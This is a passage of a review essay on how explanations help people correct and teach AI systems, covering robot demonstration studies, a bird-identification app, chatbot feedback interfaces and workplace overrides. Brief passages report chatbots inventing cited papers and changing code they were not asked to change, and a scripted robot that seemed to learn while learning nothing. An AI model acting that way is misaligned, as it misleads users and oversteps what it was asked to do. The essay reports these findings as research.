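| Attention | Preference weight | Chance of the farther path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (attentive) | 4 (cares about the distance) | 88% |
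| 1 (attentive) | 0 (indifferent) | 50% |
| 0 (inattentive) | 4 (cares about the distance) | 50% |

The predicted behaviour is the same in the last two rows. When attention is zero, the product is zero for any preference weight, so the demonstrations contain no information about the weight. More demonstrations by the same inattentive person wouldn't help. Partial attention causes a similar problem, because an attention of 0.5 and a weight of 8 also give 88%. The software therefore needs information about her attention that it can't get from her movements.

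### From scattered distances to a question

Merker and colleagues' method gets this information by asking the person to attend to a particular feature. It has six steps:

1. **Measure how much each feature varies.** In the example, the variance is 625 square centimetres for the distance and 1 square degree for the tilt. These numbers have different units, so the software can't compare them directly.
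2. **Compare the variances with reference distributions.** The researchers simulate people who control a feature and people who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. Suppose a variance of 625 is ten times as likely when people ignore the distance, and a variance of 1 is ten times as likely when people control the tilt.
3. **Pick the features she most likely neglected.** The software scores every possible set of neglected features. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the relative scores are 100 for the distance alone, 10 for both features, 10 for neither and 1 for the tilt alone. The probability that she neglected only the distance is 100 ÷ 121, or 83%.
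4. **Name them in a sentence.** The robot tells her that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.
5. **Ask for new demonstrations.** She performs the task again while considering how the robot should handle that distance.
6. **Weight the old and new demonstrations differently.** For the old ones, the software assumes low attention to the distance and high attention to everything else. For the new ones, it assumes the reverse. It then looks for the preference weights that best fit both sets.

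If the distance still varies when she is thinking about it, the software has better reason to conclude that she doesn't mind. The last step also guards against a side effect of the question. Someone concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt more, and software that weighted all demonstrations equally could conclude that keeping the cup upright matters less than it does.

Every extra feature doubles the number of sets to score, and people would tire of questions about the fork. When the table holds many objects, the researchers therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. Someone with an unusual preference might then never be asked about it. Merker and colleagues suggest extending the method so that the robot asks whether a feature matters before it requests more demonstrations.

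In simulations, the software started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then requested up to five more demonstrations. It generally learned better reward functions when it asked about the features it had detected than when it asked about random ones. The benefit was smaller for height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

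### Twelve people and a real robot arm

Merker and colleagues then tested whether the sentence helped real people give better demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. Each tried three versions of the request, in different orders, and gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop.

The researchers added each participant's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, trained a reward function on the combined set and used that function to choose paths. They scored these paths by the true reward, on a scale where the difference between the best and worst available paths is 1.

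| Version | What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| Rollout | Performed the task as it had learned it, then asked | −0.016 |
| Explanation | Named the neglected feature, then asked | +0.021 |

The version with the explanation did significantly better than the other two, but its improvement was only about 2% of the possible range. The extra demonstrations in the other two versions made the learned reward function slightly worse.

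The conditions favoured the method. The explanation always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen which feature the initial demonstrations neglected. Participants knew all four goals (keeping the mug upright, low, away from electronics and away from people) and heard them again before each version. The study therefore tested whether a correct explanation can direct people's attention. Because participants were told to care about every feature, it didn't test whether the method can distinguish features people don't care about from features they overlooked.

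The sentence did direct participants' attention. They overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas when they watched the robot instead, they often emphasised the wrong one. They found all three versions about equally demanding. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked watching the robot said it gave them a specific path to correct.

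### Explanation or weighting

The main comparison changed two things at once. In the explanation version, the software named the feature and also applied the special weighting from step 6. In the other versions, it treated all demonstrations alike, because nobody had told participants which feature to focus on.

Merker and colleagues therefore recalculated the results, treating every version the same way. Without the weighting, the explanation version scored −0.017, nearly the same as the other two versions' −0.018 and −0.016. The weighting raised its score by 0.038, which is almost all of its 0.039-point advantage over the unguided version. When they weighted the demonstrations in all three versions, the explanation version still came first, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

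So the study gives no clear evidence that the explanation led people to give demonstrations that an ordinary learning method would learn more from. Most of the measured gain came from how the software interpreted the demonstrations. The study had only 12 participants, too few to establish a modest benefit from the explanation itself, but a larger study might find one.

The explanation still matters because it justifies the weighting. In this study, the software could apply the weighting to unguided demonstrations with little loss, perhaps because participants knew all the goals and the researchers had told them to concentrate on whatever the robot didn't understand. A person at home who hears only "show me again" may repeat what she did before. If the software then assumed she was paying attention to the laptop, it would treat her inattention as a sign that she didn't care about it.

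The demonstrations changed, though not always in a helpful way. On average, participants kept about the same distance from the laptop with the explanation as without guidance (0.380 and 0.378 on the researchers' scale). But the spread between participants' averages more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.137. Merker and colleagues found that people understood the sentence in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer to the laptop, while others moved as far from it as they could. Participants knew from the sentence which feature to think about, but not what kind of answer the robot needed. The researchers suggest adding a picture or animation of the behaviour.

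Participants also differed more on the features the robot had not named, with spreads 1.1 to 3.4 times as large as without guidance. This fits the idea that people controlled those features less tightly, the side effect that the weighting is meant to handle.

### A robot that looks where it expects the object to go

A robot can also show what it has learned while the person is teaching, without stopping to ask a question. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that indicated what it expected the teacher to do next. The task was to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects farther out in the bin with the same shape.

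Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot gives an 80% probability to the rule "closest bin" and 20% to "matching shape" for the outer objects. It also assumes a teacher who follows a rule picks the bin that rule specifies 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The teacher picks up a round object whose closest bin is square. The robot's probability that the teacher will choose the square bin is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%, so it looks there.

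The robot's glance lets the teacher see the misconception and choose a more useful example. When she puts the object in the round bin, the probability of "matching shape" rises from 20% to 82%, because 0.2 × 0.9 is 4.5 times as large as 0.8 × 0.05. If she had picked a round object next to the round bin, both rules would have made the same prediction, and the robot would have learned nothing about which was right.

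In an online version, 87 people taught a virtual character that moved to its predicted bin and said the object belonged there. The effect depended on the character's initial beliefs and on what it could learn.

| The virtual learner | Effect of showing its predictions |
|---|---|
| Started with a strong preference for the closest bin | It learned the task better |
| Started with no preference | No significant difference in learning, but teachers judged its progress more accurately |
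| Could not use shape at all | It learned the task worse, but teachers judged its ability on the shape rule more accurately |

When the learner couldn't use shape, the predictions led people to give more examples of the rule it could never learn, until they realised that teaching it was impossible. A prediction can show that a robot is wrong, but not whether more teaching can fix the error. A sentence such as "I can't recognise shapes" might have led people to stop sooner, although the experiment didn't test one.

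Everyone taught first without the predictions and then with them, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. But practice wouldn't easily explain why learning improved only for the learner with a mistaken preference.

Huang and colleagues repeated this condition with 17 students and a real robot that turned its head towards the predicted bin. They deliberately didn't explain what the movement meant. Nine students realised that it was related to the robot's prediction and used it to teach the robot better. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or nodding to acknowledge the lesson, and their teaching did not improve. The robot also moved its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed. Because the groups were so small, the researchers describe these results only as trends.

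### Replaying successes and failures

Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, showed people longer samples of what a robot had learned. Twenty-six people taught a simulated robot to reach a goal from any square on a grid. After every five demonstrations, they saw the percentage of squares from which the robot now succeeded, and one group also watched five replays of the robot's learned behaviour.

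The software chose successes and failures in proportion to how often each occurred, and rounded the number of failures up. If the robot succeeded from 70% of squares, people would see three successes and two failures. Both groups knew how well the robot was doing, but the replays also showed where it failed.

Everyone who saw the replays taught the robot to succeed from every square. In the other group, six people stopped after ten sets, and four of them never reached 100%. One person without replays gave up after seeing no change in the percentage. A participant with replays noticed that the robot wouldn't learn from demonstrations on only one side of the grid.

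The replays also helped people predict what the robot would do. After the first set of demonstrations, people who had seen replays correctly predicted an average of 2.3 out of 5 moves, compared with 1.5 in the other group. By the end, the scores were 4.0 and 3.3. But people who saw replays did not rate their understanding any higher. Gu and colleagues note that each participant experienced only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

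In Merker and colleagues' study, by contrast, watching the robot did not help. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. On the grid, the teacher can easily see when the robot fails to reach the goal, and knows from the robot's starting square where to give the next demonstration. A single path for a coffee mug involves four features. If the arm passes close to a person and also a little high above the table, the viewer has to guess which feature the robot has misunderstood.

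Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Sena and Howard in which replays improved teaching only when they showed how well the robot generalised. Replays from places where people had already taught the robot, or that they had chosen themselves, made no significant difference.

Teachers can also get help with teaching itself. In an experiment in *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), novices received guidance on how to demonstrate a movement effectively, using only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they practised and by 70% on skills the guidance had not covered. This might help people who know what the robot should do but not which examples would teach it.

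### Describing what the robot values

Merker and colleagues' robot named one feature, but it could have listed everything it had learned to value. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) distinguishes two ways to explain a reward function. One is to describe the features and their weights, for example "an upright cup counts twice as much as distance from the laptop". The other is to show the resulting behaviour, as Gu and colleagues' replays did.

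A full list of weights is the most direct explanation, but it may contain too many features to think about at once, and people may not be able to predict from it how the robot will act. Software can shorten the list to the most important features, or combine several into a broader concept. Distances from the laptop, the person and the bowl might become "keeps clear of things that could get damaged or hurt". The broader concept is easier to understand, but it would hide an error in just one of the three distances.

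Sanneman and Shah also propose four tests of whether someone has understood the explanation. People can describe how the robot makes decisions, pick the relevant features from a list and rank their weights, choose the best of several paths, or demonstrate the path that they think the robot would consider best. The score for a demonstration is:

*Score = 1 − (reward of the best path − reward of the person's path) ÷ reward of the best path*

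If the best path earns 50 points under the robot's reward function and the person's path earns 40, the score is 1 − 10 ÷ 50 = 0.8. The tests that ask for paths can show whether someone who can recite the weights also knows what they mean in practice.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah found that showing people the reward function directly worked well for both simple and complex functions, although full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Combining features into broader concepts was the next most effective, and for complex functions it was associated with a lower workload. They had expected descriptions of features to work better for simple functions and examples of behaviour for complex ones. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered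 Explainable AI* (2024), Sanneman, Tucker and Shah treat the balance between understanding and workload as a central problem in designing explanations.

These experiments measured how well people understood a reward function, not whether they then taught the robot better. Understanding should help a teacher see where what the robot has learned differs from what she wants. But she may also need to know how certain the robot is. A weight of zero for the laptop could mean that the robot has good evidence that she doesn't care about it, or that the robot has no evidence. Merker and colleagues' method is designed for asking about the second case.

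### When the explanation is wrong

A robot can mislead people about what it is learning without saying anything false. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing from the lesson, but its gaze and responsiveness made it appear to learn. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it, although this had no effect on what the robot did later. A gaze cue like the one in Huang and colleagues' study is useful only if it depends on what the robot has learned.

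Spoken explanations can be wrong too. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) tested a robot that uses a language model and information from its own software to explain why it failed at a household task and suggest how a person could help. In simulated tests, its explanations were correct in all cases where it could not find an object, but in only 79% of cases where its record of the situation was wrong. Its suggestions were correct 78% of the time. The researchers have not yet tested how people respond, so it is unknown how often someone would notice a wrong suggestion before following it.

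A teacher who hears a mistaken explanation isn't warned that it is wrong, but errors can be useful when people know about them. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people corrected deliberately wrong demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and explained their reasoning aloud. The results suggest that doing both helped them remember how the robot behaves.

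In Merker and colleagues' method, a mistaken explanation could do more harm than no explanation. Suppose the woman with the coffee cup neglected the laptop, but the robot tells her that it is unsure about the height above the table. This sounds reasonable, so she demonstrates the height carefully and again pays little attention to the laptop. The software didn't identify the distance to the laptop as neglected, so it now assumes that she was attending to it in her original demonstrations. It therefore treats the variation from 20 to 70 centimetres as good evidence that she doesn't care how close the cup comes to the laptop.

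## Bird identification and chatbots: feedback from everyday users

The people in the robot experiments had come to teach, but someone who photographs a bird and opens an app just wants to know what the bird is. Nobody pays or trains her to improve the software, so she gives feedback only if she finds it worth the trouble.

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) asked everyday users what they would do with explanations. They interviewed 20 people who used Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Users upload a photo, optionally with the place and season, and Merlin lists the best-matching species. All but one of the participants used the app at least once a week.

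### Four ways to explain an identification

The researchers chose people with different levels of experience with AI and birds. Five used, studied or worked with AI every day, eight knew the basics or somewhat more, and seven knew little or nothing about it. During the interview, participants saw three of Merlin's real identifications, one right and two wrong, each with four kinds of explanation. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made up the explanations.

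| Explanation | What it showed | Common reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The regions of the photo that counted most | Some found it intuitive, but many complained that it just highlighted the whole bird |
| Examples | Similar photos of the species the app had named | Easy to understand, but it didn't show which features mattered |
| Concepts | A list of features such as "long beak", with numbers for how much each counted | Close to how birders identify birds, but the numbers were confusing |
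| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, each matched to a similar part in another photo | The favourite of 14 people, though some found it cluttered |

People's backgrounds affected what they wanted. Four participants found the list of concepts overwhelming, and three of them were among those who knew least about AI. Some participants complained that features like "long beak" were too general, and said birders would use more specific terms such as "wingbars". All four who said this had at least a few years' experience of birdwatching or could identify most local birds.

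In a survey, participants said they were curious about nearly every aspect of Merlin's AI, but in interviews, most said they wouldn't go out of their way to learn more. The exceptions were three people who worked with AI and three who were especially keen on birds. The bird enthusiasts wanted to know how the app handled difficult cases, such as mockingbirds that imitate other species.

Everyone wanted information that would help them use the app better. Several asked how confident Merlin was, and one wanted it to mark which part of a recording contained which bird. Fourteen people hoped that explanations would teach them to identify birds without the app.

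### A better photo or a report to the developers

Four participants wanted explanations to help them give Merlin better photos. One already chose unobstructed side views of the bird and sometimes increased the contrast before uploading them. Another criticised heat maps and examples because they wouldn't help her decide whether to take a different photo. Participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study had likewise been most frustrated by explanations they could do nothing about.

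Three other participants wanted to use explanations to tell the developers what had gone wrong. One suggested that if Merlin had matched part of a tree to part of a bird, users could tap that region and mark it as "not a part of the bird". Another wanted to correct the examples by pointing out which bird looked more like the one in the photo.

All three of these people worked with AI, while none of the four who wanted to take better photos did. People who know how developers train models may find it easier to see what a detailed correction could achieve. However, with so few people, the pattern may be due to chance. Someone who didn't think of correcting the app when interviewed might also still do so if the app had a button for it.

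Knowledge of birds didn't divide people in the same way. The person who suggested tapping the tree was new to birdwatching, and the one who wanted to correct the examples was an expert. A beginner can see that a branch isn't part of a bird, but judging which species a bird most resembles takes more knowledge.

A better photo can immediately help a user identify the bird she has just seen, while a report can't but might improve later versions of the app. The photo won't improve the app for anyone else unless the developers use it for training.

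An explanation could help a user decide whether to take another photo or report the error to the developers. In one case, Merlin labelled a marsh wren as a house wren, which lacks the marsh wren's white eyebrow. If the explanation shows that Merlin matched the bird's wings and tail but not its head, the user can check whether the eyebrow is visible in the photo. If a reed is covering it, she should take another photo. If it is clearly visible, another photo may not help, and the developers need to know that the app is missing it.

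This would work only if the explanations showed how the app really identified birds, and two participants asked whether they would. Another worried that explanations would make people more attached to wrong identifications. If developers then trained the app on those people's answers, it would learn their mistakes.

Kim and colleagues recorded users' wishes and impressions but didn't test whether any of the explanations led to better photos or feedback. They cite an earlier system, VizWiz, in which blind users photographed their surroundings and asked remote workers questions, such as which can contained tomato soup. The photos were often blurred or badly framed, so the designers added software that gave prompts about lighting, centring and distance, which helped users take photos that the workers could use. These prompts told people what to change without explaining how a model reached an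 answer, and may be more useful than a heat map to someone taking a photo.

### How often people comment on a chatbot's answers

Chatbot users can give feedback by typing it in their next message, without a special button. Sharma and colleagues argue that they rarely do, citing *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) for a figure of less than 4% (38,992 out of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations).

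But *WildFeedback* gives different counts, and it is unclear where the 38,992 comes from. Shi and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. They looked for feedback only in the 148,715 conversations they counted as having more than one turn, and found it in about 12.8% of them.

The measured rate of feedback depends greatly on which conversations are counted. Most WildChat conversations consist of one question and one answer, so the user never sent a second message that could have commented on the answer. A percentage of all conversations shows how much feedback a developer can expect to collect, but it understates how often people comment when they keep talking.

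The 12.8% is also uncertain because a language model, GPT-4o, identified the feedback. The researchers compared its labels with human ones on 50 conversations. GPT-4o found only 48% of the messages that expressed dissatisfaction, and 83% of the messages it flagged did express it. It missed more messages than it wrongly flagged, which suggests that the true share is higher.

However, the definition of feedback was broad. It included asking for a revision or repeating a similar question, and human annotators put about half of all expressions of dissatisfaction in this group. Only 19% pointed out a factual error. A developer who wanted comments that identify a fault would find them in just part of the feedback.

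Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) were more optimistic in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from conversations and found that newer conversations tended to contain more of it. The WildChat figures come from older versions of ChatGPT, so they may not reflect how often people give feedback today.

Brief complaints can still help train a model, though the benefit is hard to isolate. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o work out what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a better answer, then trained small models to prefer that answer to the original. On one benchmark, this raised Llama 3 8B's score from 22.9% to 34.2%. Training it instead on comparisons that GPT-4o had made without user feedback raised the score to 32.2%. So most of the gain may have come from learning from GPT-4o, and only about two percentage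 points from the users' feedback.

### Four barriers to useful feedback

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users for half an hour each to find out why people give chatbots so little useful feedback. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly used them for simpler things, such as general questions or clothing recommendations.

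The researchers analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which are to be relevant, truthful and clear, and to give the right amount of information. They identified four barriers, each a failure by the chatbot that leads the user to give worse feedback or none.

| Barrier | Example of the chatbot's failure | Example of the user's response |
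|---|---|---|
| Common ground | It loses track of the goal in a long conversation | She starts a new chat instead of correcting it |
| Verifiability | It makes up one or two of the five research papers it cites | She is short of time, so she copies the answer without checking it |
| Communication | It carries out a vague request without asking what she means | She knows what she wants but can't put it into words |
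| Informativeness | It changes parts of her code that she didn't ask it to change | She repeats her request without saying what was wrong |

Participants described giving up on feedback as a sensible way to save effort. One stopped if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice, and another found it faster to fix the answer himself. Some of the less experienced users didn't know they could correct a chatbot, and one remarked that ChatGPT had never asked. An explanation meant to improve these users' feedback must first make clear that they can give it.

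The interviews are good evidence of what people find difficult, but not of how often each barrier occurs or whether removing it would improve feedback. Sharma and colleagues investigated the second question with an experiment.

### An interface designed for feedback

They built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and added seven features to an ordinary chat window:

- **For common ground:** users could highlight a passage and attach a comment to it, and could undo or redo their changes.
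- **For communication and informativeness:** users could open a panel where the model asked questions to make a vague comment more specific. They could also get advice on a comment before sending it, or choose from ready-made requests.
- **For verifiability:** users could ask how the model had interpreted their feedback, and compare two versions of an answer side by side.

Twenty people then completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application or a plan to improve their neighbourhood. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, in random order, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks drew on their own experiences, so the model needed their feedback to do well. The researchers judged each comment and averaged the results for each person.

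| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Comments that said what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Comments that were clear | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length of a comment | 242 characters | 585 characters |
| Participants' rating of the finished text (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The differences in clarity and in the rating of the finished text were not statistically significant. The other three were.

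The first four rows measure the feedback itself, which nothing in the Merlin study does, but they measure only its form, not its accuracy or its effect on a model. Some of the judgements are also debatable. For example, Sharma and colleagues call the comment "trim to 950 words" vague, although it specifies an exact length and leaves open only what to cut.

Length is a particularly weak measure. When users commented on a highlighted passage, FeedbackGPT added the passage to their message, so some of the extra characters may be quoted text.

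The experiment also reproduced few of the problems described in the interviews. Ten of the 16 interviewees had complained that chatbots lost track of the context, but this kind of failure affected less than 4% of turns with either system. The only common problem was unverifiable content, which appeared in about half of turns with both systems. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether these features would help someone whose long conversation has already gone wrong.

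Better comments took more effort, and nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Participants rated FeedbackGPT as easier to give feedback in, but didn't rate themselves as significantly more productive with it. Because participants had all seven features at once, the experiment can't show which ones helped.

### Confirming what the user meant

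Some participants wanted the chatbot to reply to their comments so that they could clear up misunderstandings together. Sharma and colleagues recommend that chatbots confirm how they understood a comment, but they did not test this recommendation separately.

Suppose someone is writing a plan to improve her neighbourhood. The second paragraph of the chatbot's draft moves abruptly from broken street lights to a community garden. She types "the flow is not natural", one of the vague comments that Sharma and colleagues quote from real conversations. An ordinary chatbot might rewrite the whole plan in a chattier style. Instead, this one does three things before it changes anything:

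1. **It restates the comment.** It says it understands her to mean that the paragraph changes topic too suddenly, not that the wording is stiff.
2. **It shows the passage it would change.** It highlights the last sentence about the street lights and the first about the garden, and leaves the rest alone.
3. **It asks one question.** It asks whether she wants to keep the two topics in this order.

She replies that the order is fine but the two ideas need a link. The chatbot now has feedback on what to change and what to keep, and she didn't have to work out from scratch how to explain the fault.

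| Step | Barrier it addresses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the comment | Common ground | Participants wanted conversations in which both sides could clarify things, but nobody measured the effect of a restatement |
| Showing the passage | Informativeness and verifiability | Comments were more specific with FeedbackGPT, where users could highlight passages themselves |
| Asking a question | Communication | One participant said the model's questions drew out details, but comments with FeedbackGPT were not significantly clearer |

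The second step has the best support, but even that evidence is indirect. In FeedbackGPT, the user chose the passage, whereas here the chatbot does. That saves her effort but could direct her attention to the wrong place. If a different paragraph had bothered her, she might accept the suggested edit because it also looks like an improvement, and never mention the original problem.

A restatement could have the same effect. Someone who felt that the text sounded wrong but couldn't say why may agree with the first explanation she reads. The raters in Buck and colleagues' experiment similarly gave reasons closer to the model's after seeing its explanations. An open question, such as "Where did the flow first seem wrong?", would influence her less, but she would have to do more of the work herself.

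Confirming the comment before the revision has an advantage over FeedbackGPT's explanations, which came afterwards, because a plan made beforehand is easier to check. If the chatbot said it would change two sentences and then changed five, the user can see that it didn't keep to the plan without knowing how it works internally. Sharma and colleagues argue that an explanation is more faithful if the model can base it on the finished answer, but such an explanation can still be plausible without being faithful.

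This matters more when a chatbot can edit many files at once. One programmer in the interviews hesitated to give feedback unless he could specify the exact files, because otherwise the model would "mess everything up". If the model first listed the files it would change, he could correct a misunderstanding before it did damage.

The confirmed comment, "add a link between the street lights and the garden, and keep the order", could also be more useful to developers than the user's original, but the chatbot wrote most of it. Developers who want to train a model on it should also keep her original words and record whether she corrected the restatement or only agreed to it.

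## Workplaces: explanations that include colleagues and the organisation

Suppose a software company's pricing tool recommends a price for a client and lists the factors behind it. The calculation is sound, but the tool has no data on the client's budget freeze or on the discount a colleague promised last month. A seller who knows about both could give the tool's developers valuable feedback by overriding the price. But if she then loses the sale, her manager may blame her for ignoring the tool.

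Explaining the algorithm better would help with neither problem. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) proposed also showing employees what their coworkers did with earlier recommendations, which they call social transparency.

### A recommended price and three earlier sales

In workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies discussed what they would want to know about other users of an AI system. They settled on who did what with its recommendations, when and why. Ehsan and colleagues built a mock-up of a pricing tool with such a record and interviewed 29 people from six companies about it. Some were sellers, and most of the others worked on AI systems for cybersecurity or healthcare. The main part of the interview had four steps:

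1. The participant plays a seller and sees a recommended price of $100, with factors such as cost and sales quotas. She names her own price and rates her confidence in it out of 10.
2. A summary shows how many colleagues had received the recommendation before and how many had sold at the recommended price.
3. Three entries show individual colleagues' decisions. Each gives the person's name, photo and job title, whether they accepted the AI's price, whether they made the sale, the date, and a comment with their reasons. In one entry, a director called Jess had sold below cost to keep a customer.
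4. The participant names a final price and rates her confidence again.

The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and 26 of the 29 people lowered theirs. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Ehsan and colleagues interpret this as people setting prices more cautiously. However, the scenario had no right price, so the study can't show whether the new prices were better. A record that includes a director's steep discount would probably lead people to charge less whether or not this client needed a discount.

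### The tool, the decision and the company

The record showed participants how the tool had performed in the past, and many said they adjusted their trust in the tool. One designer trusted the AI less afterwards but felt more confident in her own decision. Others said they would trust a tool more if colleagues they respected had followed it. Relying on colleagues in this way is quicker than examining the tool's performance but less reliable.

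The record also included facts about the decision that the model didn't have, such as the effects of the pandemic. Participants called this "crew knowledge", the informal knowledge a team builds up through its work. It let them compare the new client with earlier ones and judge whether the same reasoning applied.

Finally, people learned what the company allowed and valued. Several took Jess's discount as permission to offer one themselves, or as a sign that keeping customers mattered more than the profit on one sale. They also knew from the names whom to ask for more details.

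This permission could affect how often people correct a system. Most participants' employers required them to use AI, and contesting it often meant time-consuming reports and reviews. A security analyst said that knowing even one colleague had done something similar would make people less afraid to act, because it spreads the risk. A record of what colleagues did might therefore prompt justified overrides that employees now hold back, but it could equally make unjustified ones easier to defend.

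*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that social transparency doesn't require access to the model's workings. Social transparency therefore avoids the problem of unfaithful model explanations, although colleagues can also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons.

### Surveillance, copying and unpaid work

Participants worried about who would see the record and what they might do with it. A record that helps an auditor trace a bad decision could also help a manager monitor staff. Some suggested showing job titles without names. This might lose little, since participants ranked what colleagues did and why as much more important than who they were or when they did it. But without names, it would be harder to ask a colleague for details.

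They also feared that people would copy the majority, a friend or someone senior. Copying makes a developer's evidence look stronger than it is. If ten sellers offer a discount because Jess did, the log contains 11 overrides but perhaps only one independent judgement. The raters who all saw the same heat map posed a similar problem.

Writing good comments takes time and mostly benefits other people. One participant said it was hard to get oncologists to give feedback on a system because they had so little time. Comments can also reveal confidential information, pile up until nobody reads them, or describe errors that a later version of the model no longer makes. Ehsan and colleagues suggest flagging changes to the model, checking the quality of comments and letting users filter for similar cases.

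### Numbers that impress for different reasons

Developers and sales staff at the same company may read the same explanation differently. Knowledge of AI seemed to affect what Merlin users wanted from explanations. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) tested its influence more directly in *The Who in XAI*, recruiting 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of programming or AI.

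Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they described those actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numbers its software used to choose a move. These numbers were estimates of how useful each possible move was, but they had no labels, so viewers couldn't tell what they measured or which move each belonged to.

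Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how confident they were that each could do its job. The robot that gave reasons came first overall in both groups. The AI students ranked the robot with numbers above the one that announced its moves on intelligence, while the other group showed no clear preference. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about twice those of the other group.

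Both the AI students and the people without AI training had unwarranted faith in the numbers, so training didn't protect people from reading too much into them. Lahaye's lecture slides, *Explainable AI* (2024), quote some of their reasons. One person without AI training "deemed it to be intelligent" because the output was impossible to understand. Some AI students valued the numbers because they thought they could do more with them if the robot failed.

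The study measured participants' impressions rather than their corrections, and participants had to rank the robots without ties, which may exaggerate slight preferences. It is still a warning for developers who judge an explanation by how it looks to them. The warning also applies to social transparency, because readers may give too much weight to a number such as "two of three colleagues rejected this price", which is based on only three sales.

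### Feedback from hospitals and a lender

Some workplaces already send employees' corrections back to developers. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model that looks for signs of breast cancer in X-ray images. Between March 2021 and December 2022, the model processed more than 593,000 examinations from 112 medical facilities in Moscow. It read each examination before a radiologist did. Radiologists and a separate testing team sent feedback to the developer, who updated the model.

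Each month, an expert radiologist also reviewed a random sample of the AI's results, 20 at first and later 80. In the second year, the expert scored each result from 0 (a false alarm) to 1 (agreement with the AI).

The share of diseased cases the model detected rose from 62% to 85%, and the share of healthy cases it correctly cleared rose from 84% to 93%. Technical faults, such as analysing only some of a patient's images, fell from 9% of examinations to 1%. But the accuracy tests used just 100 examinations, and two of the researchers worked for the developer. Because the developer received feedback from testers as well as radiologists, the study can't show how much the radiologists contributed. It also didn't compare different explanations.

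In a field experiment with a lender, some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation and others couldn't. Tian Lu, who conducted the experiment, described the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Seeing the factors barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and more likely to improve the decision. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated factors seemed to contradict each other. They wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more risky loans.

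This is closer to evidence that explanations improve feedback, since an override is a correction. But the interview gives no sample size or effect sizes, and Lu doesn't mention retraining the algorithm on the overrides.

Explanations that people understand can also lead them to make bad corrections. MIT Sloan describes a study of employees who decided how to allocate products. They overruled an algorithm that had explicit rules more often than one they couldn't interpret, because they believed they understood it well enough to find its faults, which the researchers called overconfident troubleshooting. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse. A developer who counts overrides as evidence of engagement could therefore favour explanations that encourage bad corrections.

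### One override, five possible reasons

When researchers monitored the AI in the Moscow hospitals, they treated the radiologist's conclusion as correct. That is practical when there is no biopsy result yet, but it counts every disagreement as an AI error, even though employees also override correct recommendations.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations by cause. Suppose an AI recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces the risk of hospital admission for heart failure, and five clinicians decline to prescribe it. The software records the same rejection each time, whatever the reason. The table uses examples from the paper to show how recording a short reason would distinguish the cases.

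| Recorded reason | What the override signals | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Her potassium is too high for this drug" | A possible model error, since the AI had the same test result | Use it as a correction of the recommendation |
| "He told me he doesn't take his tablets" | Local knowledge missing from the chart | Give the model a way to receive this information |
| "Our clinic requires a cardiologist's approval" | A rule | Add the rule to the system |
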